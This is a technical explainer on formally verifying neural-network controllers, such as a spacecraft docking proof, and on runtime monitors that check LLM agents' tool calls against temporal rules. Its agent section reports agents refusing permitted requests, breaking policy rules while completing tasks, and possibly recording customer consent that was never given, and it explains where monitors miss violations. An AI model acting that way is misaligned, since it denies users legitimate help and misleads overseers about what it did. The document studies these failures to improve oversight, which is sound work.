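1. Take the set of all possible positions, which at first is 0 to 10.
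2. Bound the network's output over that set. Suppose a program proves that −0.3x ≤ π(x) ≤ −0.1x throughout.
3. Push the set through the equation of motion. Under these bounds, each step leaves between 0.7 and 0.9 of the position, so the new set is 0 to 9.
4. Compare the new set with the goal and with any unsafe states. If some of it is still outside the goal, repeat from step 2 with the new set.

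After n steps, the position is at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ:

| Steps | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible position | 10 | 9 | 5.90 | 3.49 | 2.06 | 1.09 | 0.98 |

So the craft docks within 22 steps from every starting position, whatever the network does within its bounds.

Now suppose the program can prove only that −0.3x ≤ π(x) ≤ 0, which allows the craft to stand still. The largest possible position then stays at 10. This proves the safety property that the craft never drifts further out than 10, but not that it ever docks. The docking proof fails even if the real network moves the craft at every step, because the bounds are too loose to rule out standing still.

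### Tightening the bounds

Bounds are loose partly because of how programs calculate them. Most of a network is multiplication and addition, which are easy to bound. A simple nonlinear function sits between the layers, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a ReLU's input z is between −1 and 1, a program can bound its output below by 0 and above by the straight line (z + 1)/2. At z = 0, the upper bound is 0.5, but the true output is 0. Every such neuron adds slack, which builds up over layers and time steps.

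A program loses even more precision if it doesn't track which outputs go with which states. In the example, positions range from 0 to 10 and movements from −3 to 0. A program that keeps only these two ranges must include the case where a craft at position 10 doesn't move, although the network can output zero only at position 0. The program's upper bound on the position therefore stays at 10, and the liveness proof fails again.

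Splitting the set of positions tightens the bound. For positions from 5 to 10, the movement is at most −0.5, so the next position is at most 9.5. Positions from 0 to 5 can't end up above 5. The bound for the whole set therefore drops from 10 to 9.5, and finer splits bring it closer to 9. Branch and bound automates this by bounding each piece, setting aside the pieces that pass, and splitting the rest.

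CLIPPER, a program Akinwande and colleagues presented in September 2026, can split the range of a state variable at any time step, not just at the start. It can also split on a neuron, with one case for positive inputs and one for negative, so that the ReLU is exactly linear in each. It chooses the split that it estimates will improve the bound most. In two tests with equal numbers of pieces, splitting at later steps as well as at the start made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller.

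Akinwande and colleagues ran CLIPPER and five other tools on 12 problems from a verification competition. In four of the problems the specification is false, so it can't be proved. Of the eight true specifications, CLIPPER proved six and the next best tool, CORA, proved five. No tool proved the remaining two, which are for a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a version of the docking problem.

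CORA was faster on three problems in which a vehicle turns, probably because it can represent sets with slanted sides. CLIPPER stores each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. When a square set of states rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest such box that contains it has twice the area, and the next step has to start from the larger box.

The usual test for liveness is also stricter than the requirement, because it passes only if the whole set is inside the goal at some single time step. This works in the example because a craft that has docked stays docked. But suppose one craft drifts through a docking circle from step 40 to step 45, and another, with a different starting point, arrives at step 50. Both satisfy "eventually docked", but they are never inside at the same step. The tool then reports "inconclusive", which doesn't mean the specification is false. Splitting the starting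 region into early and late arrivals may fix this.

### Certificates

Following a set for 22 steps puts 22 copies of the network into the calculation, unless the program throws away information between steps. A certificate needs only one step. It is a function V that gives every state a number, and it must meet three conditions for some constants α > β and ε > 0:

- V is at most β at every starting state.
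- Wherever V is at most β and the system hasn't reached its goal, V falls by at least ε in the next step.
- V is at least α at every unsafe state.

If V also has a lower bound, it can't keep falling forever, so the system must reach the goal. V never rises above β on the way, so the system never enters an unsafe state.

For the craft on the line, V(x) = x is a certificate. Outside the goal, x is more than 1 and each step reduces x by at least 10%, so V falls by at least 0.1 per step. V has to fall from 10 to 1, which takes at most 90 steps. Using V(x) = ln x gives a much tighter deadline. Each step then lowers V by at least 0.105, and V has to fall by 2.303, which takes at most 22 steps. The choice of certificate therefore matters a lot when the requirement includes a deadline.

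The fixed amount ε is essential. Suppose a craft at position x moves next to 2 + 0.9(x − 2). Starting from 10, it gets closer to 2 at every step, but by less each time, and never reaches 2.

Engineers traditionally designed certificates by hand or restricted themselves to simple equations. A neural certificate is a second network trained to serve as V. Training only makes the conditions likely to hold at the sampled states, so a verifier checks them for all states. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program adds nearby states to the training data, retrains the network and checks again.

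### The docking proof

Hobbs and colleagues report that researchers at Stanford proved that a neural network for two-dimensional docking always docks from anywhere in a bounded region and never docks too fast. They cite *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), but the new proof in that paper establishes less than this, and the paper refers to a companion paper for the full result.

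The weaker proof covers positions up to 25 metres from the chief in each direction and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second. It shows that within 12 steps, either the distance or the speed falls by a fixed amount. Speed can't fall forever, so the craft must eventually get closer. It could then move away again, and Mandal and colleagues state that the proof doesn't establish that the craft will dock. The program divided the region into 71 pieces and took about 3.8 hours in total.

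They also tried reachability analysis, both forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, without success. They then tried dividing the states into cells and drawing an arrow from one cell to another if at least one state in the first could lead to a state in the second. A path of arrows can enter a cell at one state and leave it from a different one, which no real run can do. Every cell had a path leading out of the region, so the method couldn't prove docking from any of them.

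The companion paper, the source of the docking example, succeeded with neural certificates:

| | Docking proof with certificates |
|---|---|
| Controller | Five networks, each with two hidden layers of 20 neurons |
| Certificates | Five networks, each with two hidden layers of 30 neurons |
| Starting positions | Up to 11 metres from the chief in each direction |
| Property | The craft reaches a 0.7-metre square around the chief and never enters an unsafe state |
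| Computing time | 5.7 hours at best, including training |

Mandal and colleagues built the controller in five stages because a single certificate did not cover all the starting positions. For starting positions up to 3 metres away, only two of five attempts succeeded within 12 hours, and for 4 metres none did. The first network docks from within 3 metres. The second starts from up to 5 metres away and brings the craft to a state that the first certificate covers. The remaining networks extend the range to 11 metres in the same way, and a simple rule switches between the networks. The 5.7 hours counts only the fastest of five attempts at each stage, so the total computation was greater.

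This does prove liveness for a learned controller, but the result is narrow. In the original problem, the craft can start up to 150 metres away, and the proven square covers less than 1% of that area. The proof is also for networks trained jointly with their certificates to make them provable. The original network, with two layers of 256 neurons, failed even the weaker test. Starting about 0.7 metres from the chief, the craft flew steadily away and turned round only after many steps.

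The proof also doesn't give a useful deadline. Each certificate V starts at no more than 1 and has to fall by only ε = 0.0000001 per step. If V could fall as far as 0 before the craft docked, a single stage could take ten million steps, or almost four months at one step per second. In simulation, networks of similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. The certificates prove F docked, but to prove F[0,T] docked for a realistic T, an engineer would need either a much larger ε or a successful reachability analysis.

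### Certificates when chance is involved

Sometimes no worst-case proof is possible. Suppose the craft's thruster misfires at random, with probability 0.1 at each step. A normal step multiplies the position by 0.8, and a misfire multiplies it by 1.1. In the worst case, the thruster misfires at every step and the craft drifts away forever.

A probabilistic certificate requires V to fall by at least ε on average, given the current state, instead of every time. V must also never be negative. The system then reaches its goal with probability 1, and the average number of steps is at most the starting value of V divided by ε. (Functions that never rise on average are called supermartingales.)

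Here each step multiplies the position by 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.83 on average. With V(x) = x, V therefore falls by an average of at least 0.17 per step outside the goal, so the expected number of steps to dock is at most 10/0.17, or about 59.

We can also use the same numbers to bound the chance that a craft has not docked by a given step. If a docked craft counts as being at position 0, the average position after n steps is at most 10 × 0.83ⁿ. Every craft that has not docked is at a position above 1, so the chance of not having docked is also at most 10 × 0.83ⁿ, which drops below 1% at step 38.

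Safety can be verified similarly. If V never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches some level L is at most its starting value divided by L. With V(x) = x, the chance that the craft ever drifts out to 100 is at most 10%. With V(x) = x⁴, which also falls on average, the bound is 0.01%. Both bounds apply to the same craft, so a weak guarantee may only reflect a weak choice of certificate.

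The guarantee depends on the probability of a misfire. If one misfire makes the next more likely, the average step may stop moving the craft closer to its goal, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

### Searching for a failure

Suppose the craft on the line has a deadline of 20 steps. The reachability bound after 20 steps is 1.22, so the proof fails. But if the actual network always reduces the position to 0.85 of its previous value at each step, the craft is at 0.39 or closer by then and meets the deadline easily. The engineer can't tell from the failed proof whether the craft can miss the deadline or the bound is too loose.

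Falsification looks for an actual run that violates the specification, guided by robustness scores, as in Maqbool and Roßmann's work on traffic jams. For F[0,20] (x ≤ 1), the robustness of a run is 1 minus the smallest position in the first 20 steps. A run with a negative score refutes the specification, and the engineer can study it or add it to the training data. If every tested run has a positive score, the specification may still be false. The method also needs a deadline, since no finite run can refute a plain "eventually".

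Random sampling is easier to set up but can miss unsafe states. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, compared it with their own method on a simulated lunar rover that doesn't know its exact position. Their method works backwards from collisions on a grid of states to find every grid state from which some sequence of position errors leads to a crash. They also ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each of these grid states, and the simulations missed many of the unsafe ones.

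This is probably because random errors tend to cancel out, while a crash needs errors that keep pushing in the same direction. If a crash requires an error in the worst tenth of its range ten times in a row, only one random run in ten billion will crash. The sampled results also stopped changing within the first tenth of the simulations, so a tester could easily have concluded there was nothing left to find.

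### What a clean test record shows

The statistics used for deadlines apply to any kind of failure. After 300 independent runs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. This works for a network of any size, with any kind of input, because the calculation uses only the outcomes of the runs.

The test conditions must match those in use for the test results to apply. Suppose a controller always fails from one kind of starting position, and each test run has a 1% chance of starting there. The chance that 300 runs include no such start, so that the controller passes, is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If 20% of real missions start that way, a controller that passed will fail in a fifth of them.

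The testers must also decide on the number of runs beforehand and count every failure. With one failure, they need 473 runs instead of about 300 to reach the same conclusion. A subtler mistake is to train many networks and keep one that passes. If 14 networks each have a failure rate of 1%, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will complete 300 runs without failing. The testers should therefore test the chosen network again on new runs. Runs from a falsification search don't count towards the 300, because the optimiser selected them.

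Statistical testing also needs many runs when failures are rare. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not with real spacecraft.

### Scale

Critics have good reason to say that formal proof scales poorly. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so even the 40 hidden neurons of one docking network could in principle produce about a trillion cases for a single step. The size of a grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the rover's three variables need a million grid points, and the quadrotor's 12 would need 10²⁴. Hobbs and colleagues call the docking proof state of the art, but say it shows that current methods are limited to few inputs and outputs and fairly simple physics.

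One reply is that the tools are improving quickly. On one benchmark, CLIPPER took 0.7 seconds, while OvertPoly, an earlier program from the same research group, took 562 seconds. Branch and bound also rarely has to examine every case, because one good bound can settle a huge number of them at once.

Another reply is that controllers can be small, like the docking networks, and that designers can choose inputs, rewards and network sizes that make the proof easier. This is reasonable for a controller that receives a few measurements, but it won't help a team that has to verify a large network someone else trained.

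A team can also leave the network unproven and put a safety filter after it, as the STARS programme did. This works well for safety, but liveness needs a separate argument. One of the safe options in STARS is an elliptical orbit around the chief, where the craft can stay indefinitely without using fuel or colliding. If the filter keeps the craft in this orbit, the craft obeys the collision rules but never docks.

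### Camera images

Reachability analysis needs a set of inputs over which to bound the network's output. When the input comes from a camera, no equation gives the image seen from each position, and a set of every possible combination of pixels would be useless.

Lin and colleagues leave the images out of the safety check by treating the vision network as an instrument with a limited error. In one example, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second, and a network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate its heading and distance from the centreline. They measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator, then checked whether any sequence of errors within given limits could push the aircraft 10 metres off the centreline in 20 seconds. From the chosen starting point, the aircraft was provably safe for limits that covered up to 99.68% of the measured errors. At 99.7%, the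 original controller was no longer safe, but some controllers with different steering settings were.

At ten images per second, the aircraft takes 200 images in 20 seconds. Even with that coverage, if the errors were independent, there would be a 47% chance that at least one fell outside the limits, and the proof doesn't apply to such a run. A single large error probably wouldn't push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof doesn't establish that. The limits also come from simulated images, and real ones may produce larger errors.

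Perception errors weaken liveness guarantees more than safety guarantees. If the craft on the line misjudges its position by up to 0.5, its next position is at most 0.9x + 0.05, and the guaranteed docking time rises from 22 steps to 28. If the error can be as large as 1, the bound becomes 0.9x + 0.1, whose iterates approach 1 but never reach it. We can then no longer prove that the craft docks, although we can still prove that it never drifts beyond 10.

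Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, keep images as the controller's input but describe them with fewer numbers. They train one network to compress driving images and another, the decoder, to rebuild them. They then join the decoder to the controller and verify the pair, for example to show that every image in a region associated with left turns makes the car steer left. The result covers only images that the decoder can produce, so it may not hold for unusual scenes. It also covers only a single decision, so it can't show that the car reaches its destination.

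Treating vision as an instrument is more useful for temporal requirements, as long as someone keeps checking the error limits. Those limits can also be used to set operating rules. The lunar rover's position error grows while it drives in the dark, and turning on its headlights resets the error but uses energy. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover could safely drive from each state before it had to turn them on.

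### Errors in the physics

The docking proof treats its equations of motion as exact, although they are a linear approximation, and it includes no disturbances, such as a thruster that delivers slightly too much force. Because the required fall is only 0.0000001 per step, a very small push could break the second condition for a certificate. Training aimed for a fall a thousand times larger, but only at sampled states, and the verifier didn't check for this larger fall.

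The standard reply is to include the errors in the proof, as Akinwande and colleagues do by allowing any disturbance within stated limits. For the craft on the line, a push of up to 0.05 per step has the same effect as misjudging the position by 0.5, so the deadline again becomes 28 steps. This works well when engineers can measure the disturbances. But the proof doesn't cover a disturbance that nobody included, such as a fuel leak that changes how the craft responds. Widening the limits eventually makes liveness impossible to prove.

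Dividing time into steps is another approximation. CLIPPER's benchmarks describe continuous motion, which Akinwande and colleagues replaced with a sequence of short straight steps. They warn that the resulting system can behave differently from the continuous one. A proof about the stepped system therefore applies to the continuous one only with an extra argument about the approximation and about what happens between steps.

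Finally, the network in the proof may differ slightly from the one on board. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round. Other researchers have found inputs for which a rounded network violates a property that a verifier had proved. The order in which a processor adds numbers can also change the output. The docking certificates have little margin for such errors, since neighbouring 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart.

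A larger margin in the certificate would absorb most rounding errors. Engineers can also use networks with integer arithmetic, which gives the same sum in any order, but they must then verify the integer version with different tools.

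## Checking temporal rules on language-model agents

The docking proofs took hours for networks with a few dozen neurons, so there is little hope of proving that a large language model will follow a rule in every possible conversation. But an agent can issue a refund only through a tool call, and a monitor between the agent and its tools can check each call against the rules before the payment system receives it.

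### From a rule to a monitor

Suppose the refund agent has to follow three rules:

- Approval: (¬refund U approved) ∨ G ¬refund
- Limit: G(refund → amount ≤ 42)
- Confirmation: G(refund → F confirm)

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use a similar example, with the same limit of 42 dollars, to explain their monitor, ContrAgent. When the agent proposes a call, the monitor takes these steps:

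1. It evaluates each proposition. The name of the call settles "refund", and its arguments settle "amount ≤ 42". "Approved" becomes true when the approval tool returns a yes.
2. It advances an automaton for each rule. The one for the approval rule starts in the state "waiting". An approval moves it to "approved", where it stays, and a refund moves it from "waiting" to "broken", which has no way out.
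3. It rejects the call if any rule is now permanently violated, and otherwise passes the call on.

| Proposed call | Approval rule | Limit rule | Confirmation rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 30 dollars | Broken | Holds | Confirmation owed | Reject |
| Ask the supervisor, who says yes | Approved | Holds | Nothing owed | Allow |
| Refund 50 dollars | Approved | Broken | Confirmation owed | Reject |
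| Refund 42 dollars | Approved | Holds | Confirmation owed | Allow |
| Look up another order | Approved | Holds | Confirmation owed | Allow |
| Send a confirmation | Approved | Holds | Nothing owed | Allow |

The limit applies to each refund separately, so the agent could still issue ten refunds of 42 dollars. ContrAgent can prevent this by keeping counters, such as the number of refunds so far, and comparing them with a bound.

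After the monitor rejects a call, it has to undo that call's effect on the automata. If the approval rule stayed in the "broken" state after the first row, the monitor would reject everything from then on, including the approved refund. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, points out that this would be correct for a rule about what the agent attempts, but wouldn't show that the later calls are unsafe. ContrAgent undoes the step and sends the agent the reason for the rejection and what to do first. Restarting the monitor after each rejection would be simpler, but Ferrando warns that this can erase an approval the agent had obtained.

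Ferrando also explains when such a monitor prevents violations. Every refund must pass through the monitor, and if the monitor rejects a call or crashes, the call must not go through. The monitor must also handle calls one at a time. Otherwise, two simultaneous refunds could both pass under a rule that allows one refund per case, because each check sees a history without refunds.

The verdict on a rule also depends on what the log records. "Approved" has to come from the approval system's record for the case in question, because an agent may say that a supervisor has approved when none has. Removing events from the log can change the verdict too. If an approval expires after six events, filtering out lookups can make an expired approval appear valid.

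### Why "eventually confirm" never blocks a call

The confirmation rule causes no rejections in the table because, like the complaint rule, it is a liveness property, so no call can permanently violate it. A monitor that only rejects calls also can't make the agent send a message.

One solution is to check the rule when the session ends. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any obligations it hasn't met and records a violation if the agent ends the session anyway. This gives a definite verdict, but too late to stop a payment the agent has already made.

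Another solution is to require the confirmation as the next action, with G(refund → X confirm). ContrAgent then tells the agent to confirm as soon as the refund goes through, and rejects any other call. If the agent has to look up the customer's email address before it can confirm, ContrAgent rejects the lookup and the agent is stuck.

A less strict rule allows a few steps in between. The policy language in *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can require a response within the next ℓ events. If the response is still due at the last of these events, a monitor could in principle reject any other call, but VIGIL checks open obligations only when the run ends.

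If the agent has to close each case with a tool call, the author can also make the confirmation a condition for closing:

G(refund → (¬close U confirm))

The monitor can then reject an early attempt to close the case while allowing lookups. The end-of-session check is still needed if the customer leaves and nobody closes the case.

### Assumptions about the environment

Some rules make sense only if the agent's tools work. For example, an agent can't stay within a customer's authorised limit if the service that supplies the limit returns nonsense. ContrAgent therefore writes each rule as an assume-guarantee contract, a format from the design of physical systems. The assumption A describes what the environment must do, such as return valid limits, and the guarantee G describes what the agent must do when A holds. A session satisfies the contract if A → G is true.

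While the session runs, each contract has one of three values. It is "idle" if the environment has permanently violated the assumption, "fail" if the agent has permanently violated the guarantee while the assumption could still hold, and "active" otherwise. An operator can tell from the report whether to fix the agent or the limit service.

Like any conditional requirement, this contract doesn't bind the agent when an assumption fails. If the limit service breaks down and the agent refunds a thousand dollars, the agent hasn't violated the contract. ContrAgent can help by withholding a tool result that violates an assumption, but a limit that must always hold should have no assumptions.

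ContrAgent also checks its library of contracts for conflicts before use. It uses a solver to determine whether a single trace can satisfy every assumption and every guarantee. If no trace can, it searches for the smallest sets of contracts that clash. It reports a set as a conflict only if the assumptions in it are compatible, since contracts that never apply together can't conflict.

Like any consistency check, this one can miss conflicts that arise only after a trigger. Suppose one rule requires the next action after a refund to be a confirmation, and another requires it to be an entry in the accounts. A session without refunds satisfies both rules, so the check finds no conflict. After a refund, though, every action would break at least one rule and be rejected, so the agent could do nothing.

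A language model drafts ContrAgent's contracts, and people review them using a translation back into English, but mistakes can still get through. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a rule that after reading untrusted content, the agent needs a new confirmation before it sends anything. Their formula has the form (¬send U reconfirm) ∨ G ¬send, which doesn't mention reading. One confirmation at the start of the session therefore permits every later message, whatever the agent reads in between.

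### The procedure in the prompt or in a monitor

Developers usually give an agent a procedure by writing it in the prompt. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the benchmark SOPBench, tested how well this works. The agent read the rules of a bank, a library or another service in plain language, while a program enforced the same rules on a parallel copy of the task. An agent passed only if it broke no rule, left the database in the right state and made every required check, so one that guessed correctly without checking failed. GPT-4o passed 69% of the 663 tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49%. The reasoning model o1 passed 92%, but it was tested only on the healthcare tasks.

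Xiao and colleagues used a later version of the benchmark, with seven services, to compare prompts with monitors. In some tasks the procedure permits what the customer wants, and in others it forbids it. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per service:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
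| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The agent that scored 32% had never seen the procedure, so the rise to 98% overstates ContrAgent's benefit. Compared with an agent that had the procedure in its prompt, ContrAgent improved blocking by only four percentage points. It improved more on permitted tasks, where the prompted agent often refused requests it should have granted.

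Long procedures made this much worse. With ten or more constraints, the agent with the prompt completed 18% of permitted tasks, while the one with ContrAgent completed all of them. With only one or two constraints, the agent with the prompt did better, at 87% against 78%. Both methods blocked every forbidden task in these short procedures, so a team with a very short procedure may not need a monitor.

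On a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt's blocking rate fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. This is the best argument for a monitor, since its verdict depends on the call and not on how well the model follows the prompt. But completion of permitted tasks with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, since the agent still has to find the right call when the monitor stops a wrong one.

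The 98% is probably too optimistic for other settings. Xiao and colleagues compiled the contracts from the same procedures that define the benchmark's right answers, so the test is weak evidence for how well a team's own rules would work. They also ran the contracts on 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by many models and caught only 75% of them. Perfect information about the most influential proposition would have added only 0.3 points, so they attribute the misses to gaps in the rules. For Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, the contracts caught 55% of 95 unsafe runs. Those recordings may contain subtler violations, if the agents had the procedure in their prompts and avoided the obvious ones. For 19 of the 23 models, the contracts raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs.

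The sample of recordings contained 417 unsafe runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 14 by the newer GPT-5, so the gap between prompts and monitors is likely smaller for current models.

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't always leave an agent useful. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give evidence from a single study like this their lowest rating for certainty. ContrAgent may have avoided the problem because its rules also covered the other routes and it sent the agent instructions on what to do next.

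### Successful runs that broke the rules

Most agent benchmarks check only the outcome. In τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, an agent succeeds if the database ends in the right state and the customer gets the right information. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a task completed by breaking rules a "corrupt success".

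*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who had several flights on the same day and asked the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to cancel two of them. The agent cancelled the right flights and got a perfect score. But it had also written to the customer in the same message as a tool call four times, which the airline's policy forbids.

Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts for 37 rules from the three policies and ran them on recorded τ²-bench conversations. They counted a task as reliable if the agent got the right outcome in all four attempts and broke no rule in any of them. For Claude 3.7, no task met this standard. The table shows how much of that result comes from the rule against mixing text and tool calls:

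| Service | Right outcome in all four attempts | Also broke no rule | Also broke no rule, without the rule on mixed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 60% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| Telephone company | 25% | 0% | 19% |

So one rule accounts for almost the whole gap for the shop and most of it for the other services. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97% to 99% of its successful runs. The rule may have a good purpose, such as stopping an agent from announcing a cancellation before the system confirms it. But an operator would probably worry more about o4-mini, which in 46% of its successful telephone runs acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

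Requiring four clean attempts also magnifies small problems. An agent that breaks a rule in 5% of runs, independently each time, fails this requirement on about 19% of tasks. Counting violations of each rule is more useful than computing a single reliability score, because it shows which rules cause the failures.

### Agent-C: checking a call as the model writes it

ContrAgent waits for a complete call and then accepts or rejects it. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Agent-C, which builds the check into the process that generates the call. Its rules use five main forms:

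- Forall: every call to a tool meets a condition.
- Exists: at least one call to a tool meets a condition.
- Before: a call requires an earlier call to another tool.
- After: a call requires a later call to another tool.
- Seq: a call to one tool and a later call to another both occur.

The rules can compare arguments, so that a login counts only for the customer's own orders. They can also query the tools' data, for example to check that a refund goes to the original payment method.

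When the model has written the name and arguments of a call, Agent-C adds the call to the history and uses a solver to check whether any continuation would satisfy the rules. If the solver finds one, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. With open-weight models, Agent-C can restart generation from the beginning of the call. Commercial providers don't give access to the necessary probabilities, so with their models it has to send the whole prompt again. After a set number of failed attempts, it records an error and lets the agent continue without the call.

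Agent-C's solver checks all the rules together, an advantage over ContrAgent's separate automata. If one rule requires a confirmation after each refund and another has already made confirmations impossible, Agent-C can reject the refund.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on an earlier version of the benchmark, τ-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 77.4% of tasks without Agent-C and 100% with it. The 77.4% combines very different kinds of task:

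| Tasks | Number | Followed the rules without Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, ordinary | 115 | 93% |
| Airline, ordinary | 50 | 70% |
| Shop, customer wants something forbidden | 17 | 24% |
| Airline, customer wants something forbidden | 17 | 47% |

On ordinary tasks alone, the model already followed the rules 86% of the time. Agent-C's design also guarantees the 100% score, because it lets through only calls that satisfy the formulas, and an agent that refused every request would score just as well on most rules. The agent didn't become less useful, which is a more informative result. The share of ordinary tasks it completed within the rules rose from 77% to 80% for the shop and from 42% to 44% for the airline. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, the share for the shop rose from 26% to 53%. With that model, Agent-C increased the average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

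Agent-C can express the confirmation rule with After:

After(refund(order = a), True, confirm(order = b), a = b)

This rule requires every refund to be followed by a confirmation for the same order. It is an unbounded response, meaning the confirmation has no deadline, so Agent-C checks the rule when the agent tries to end the session. If a confirmation is missing, the session ends with an error, and the guarantee that the run satisfies every rule doesn't apply.

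The language can't express some other response rules. It has no "next" operator, so it can't require the confirmation to be the next action or to come within three actions. After also can't refer to the results of calls, so it can require the agent to call the confirmation tool but can't require the message to arrive. A refund that the payment system declines still needs a confirmation for the same reason.

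The position of "or" matters here as much as in temporal logic. Kamath and colleagues wrote a rule requiring an agent to identify a customer by email, or by name and postcode, before reading the customer's details. The rule joins two Before rules with "or", and each Before rule covers every call in the session. An agent that identifies one customer by email and another by name and postcode therefore violates the combined rule, although it identified both properly. The error makes this rule too strict only when an agent handles two customers in one session, but the same error in another rule could block a lot of legitimate work.

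### What the agent says

This kind of monitor covers calls, arguments and results. The refund agent could follow all three of its rules and still tell the customer that the money will arrive tomorrow, even though it will take a week. ContrAgent can search a message for a word or pattern, but it can't check whether the message is true.

The problem also affects rules that look purely procedural. Many policies require the customer's consent before the agent changes an order, and customers give consent in ordinary language. Kamath and colleagues add a tool that the agent calls to record this consent. If the agent takes "fine, whatever" for a yes, or records a consent that the customer never gave, every formula still holds. The 100% therefore depends partly on the agent's own account of the conversation.

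*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes TemporalGuard, a tool that turns messages into atomic propositions and checks rules about their order. This extends temporal rules to messages, but something still has to decide whether a message counts as consent.

A simpler kind of failure occurs when the log omits events that a rule depends on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded benchmark runs. Each rule required an approval before a risky action such as a payment. The rules raised an alarm in 29% of harmless runs overall and 79% of harmless banking runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rule against payments without approval treated every payment as a violation. Teams that want to enforce rules about earlier events have to log those events first.

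### A second model as judge

Another language model can read the whole conversation and judge whether the agent followed the policy, including rules about meaning. In the airline example, Sharma and colleagues' judge also flagged the agent for breaking a rule against subjective remarks by commenting on the customer's travel plans, a violation that no rule about tool calls could have caught.

But judges have done badly at approving calls while an agent works. The second model in the SOPBench comparison blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 24% of permitted ones. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a judge model with 8 billion parameters, on Qwen3-32B's shop tasks. With DynaGuard, the agent followed the rules 77% of the time, up from 38% with no checks, but it completed only 10% of tasks within the rules, down from 26%. Larger, newer judges would probably do better.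 On one collection of recorded runs, a judge based on Gemini 2 with a memory of earlier cases detected unsafe behaviour better than ContrAgent, which mostly missed cases that depended on meaning.

Judges can also enforce rules that nobody wrote. Sharma and colleagues' tool marked the airline agent down for not checking the reservations again after cancelling them, a step that came from a plan a language model had predicted for the task. Checking again may be good practice, but an operator can't easily tell from the score whether the agent broke the airline's policy or only departed from the predicted plan.

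An automaton is therefore the better choice for rules about the order or arguments of calls, because it is faster and gives the same verdict every time. A judge is worth adding for rules about meaning. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, can combine different kinds of monitor and block a call if any of them reports a violation. The operator then has to decide what happens if the judge doesn't return a verdict in time. Letting the call through leaves it unchecked against the rules about meaning, while blocking it means that a slow judge can stop the whole service.

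### Probabilistic rules

Some systems replace the strict verdict with a probability. Xiao and colleagues mention ShieldAgent, which turns policy documents into probabilistic rules, and ABC, which requires an agent to satisfy its contracts with a certain probability. ProbGuard uses a learned model of the agent to estimate the risk of a future violation and intervenes when that risk passes a threshold.

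There is little reason to require the approval rule to hold for only 99% of refunds, because a monitor can block every unapproved refund that reaches it. Under the 99% requirement, a system could let through a hundred unapproved refunds in ten thousand.

The confirmation rule is a better candidate, because no strict monitor can enforce it by blocking. If agents tend to forget the confirmation when a customer changes the subject, a risk estimate could prompt a reminder then, long before the session ends. But the estimate is based on past behaviour, so it may be wrong when the model changes or a new kind of complaint comes in.

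An operator may also want a rule about a rate, such as "at most 1% of this month's refunds go unconfirmed". Ordinary temporal logic can't express this directly because it has no way to add up numbers. *SoK* recommends richer logics or languages that can compute totals over a stream of events. The monitor then has to read the logs of every session in the month, and it can raise an alarm about the rate but can't identify which refund to block.

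## Requirements traceability in safety standards

A regulator who approves an aircraft or a car must judge from many tests, proofs and logs whether it is safe. Traceability makes this easier by recording which requirement each piece of evidence supports. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that forward links confirm that developers have implemented and tested every requirement, while backward links confirm that each line of code and each test has a requirement that justifies it.

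DO-178C is the main guidance for software on board civil aircraft. It sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could do, with level A for catastrophic failures and level D for minor ones. For critical software, the traceability chain links system requirements, high-level requirements, low-level requirements, code and tests. System requirements describe what the equipment must do, and high-level requirements describe what the software must do to achieve that. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly.

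### A warning traced down to code

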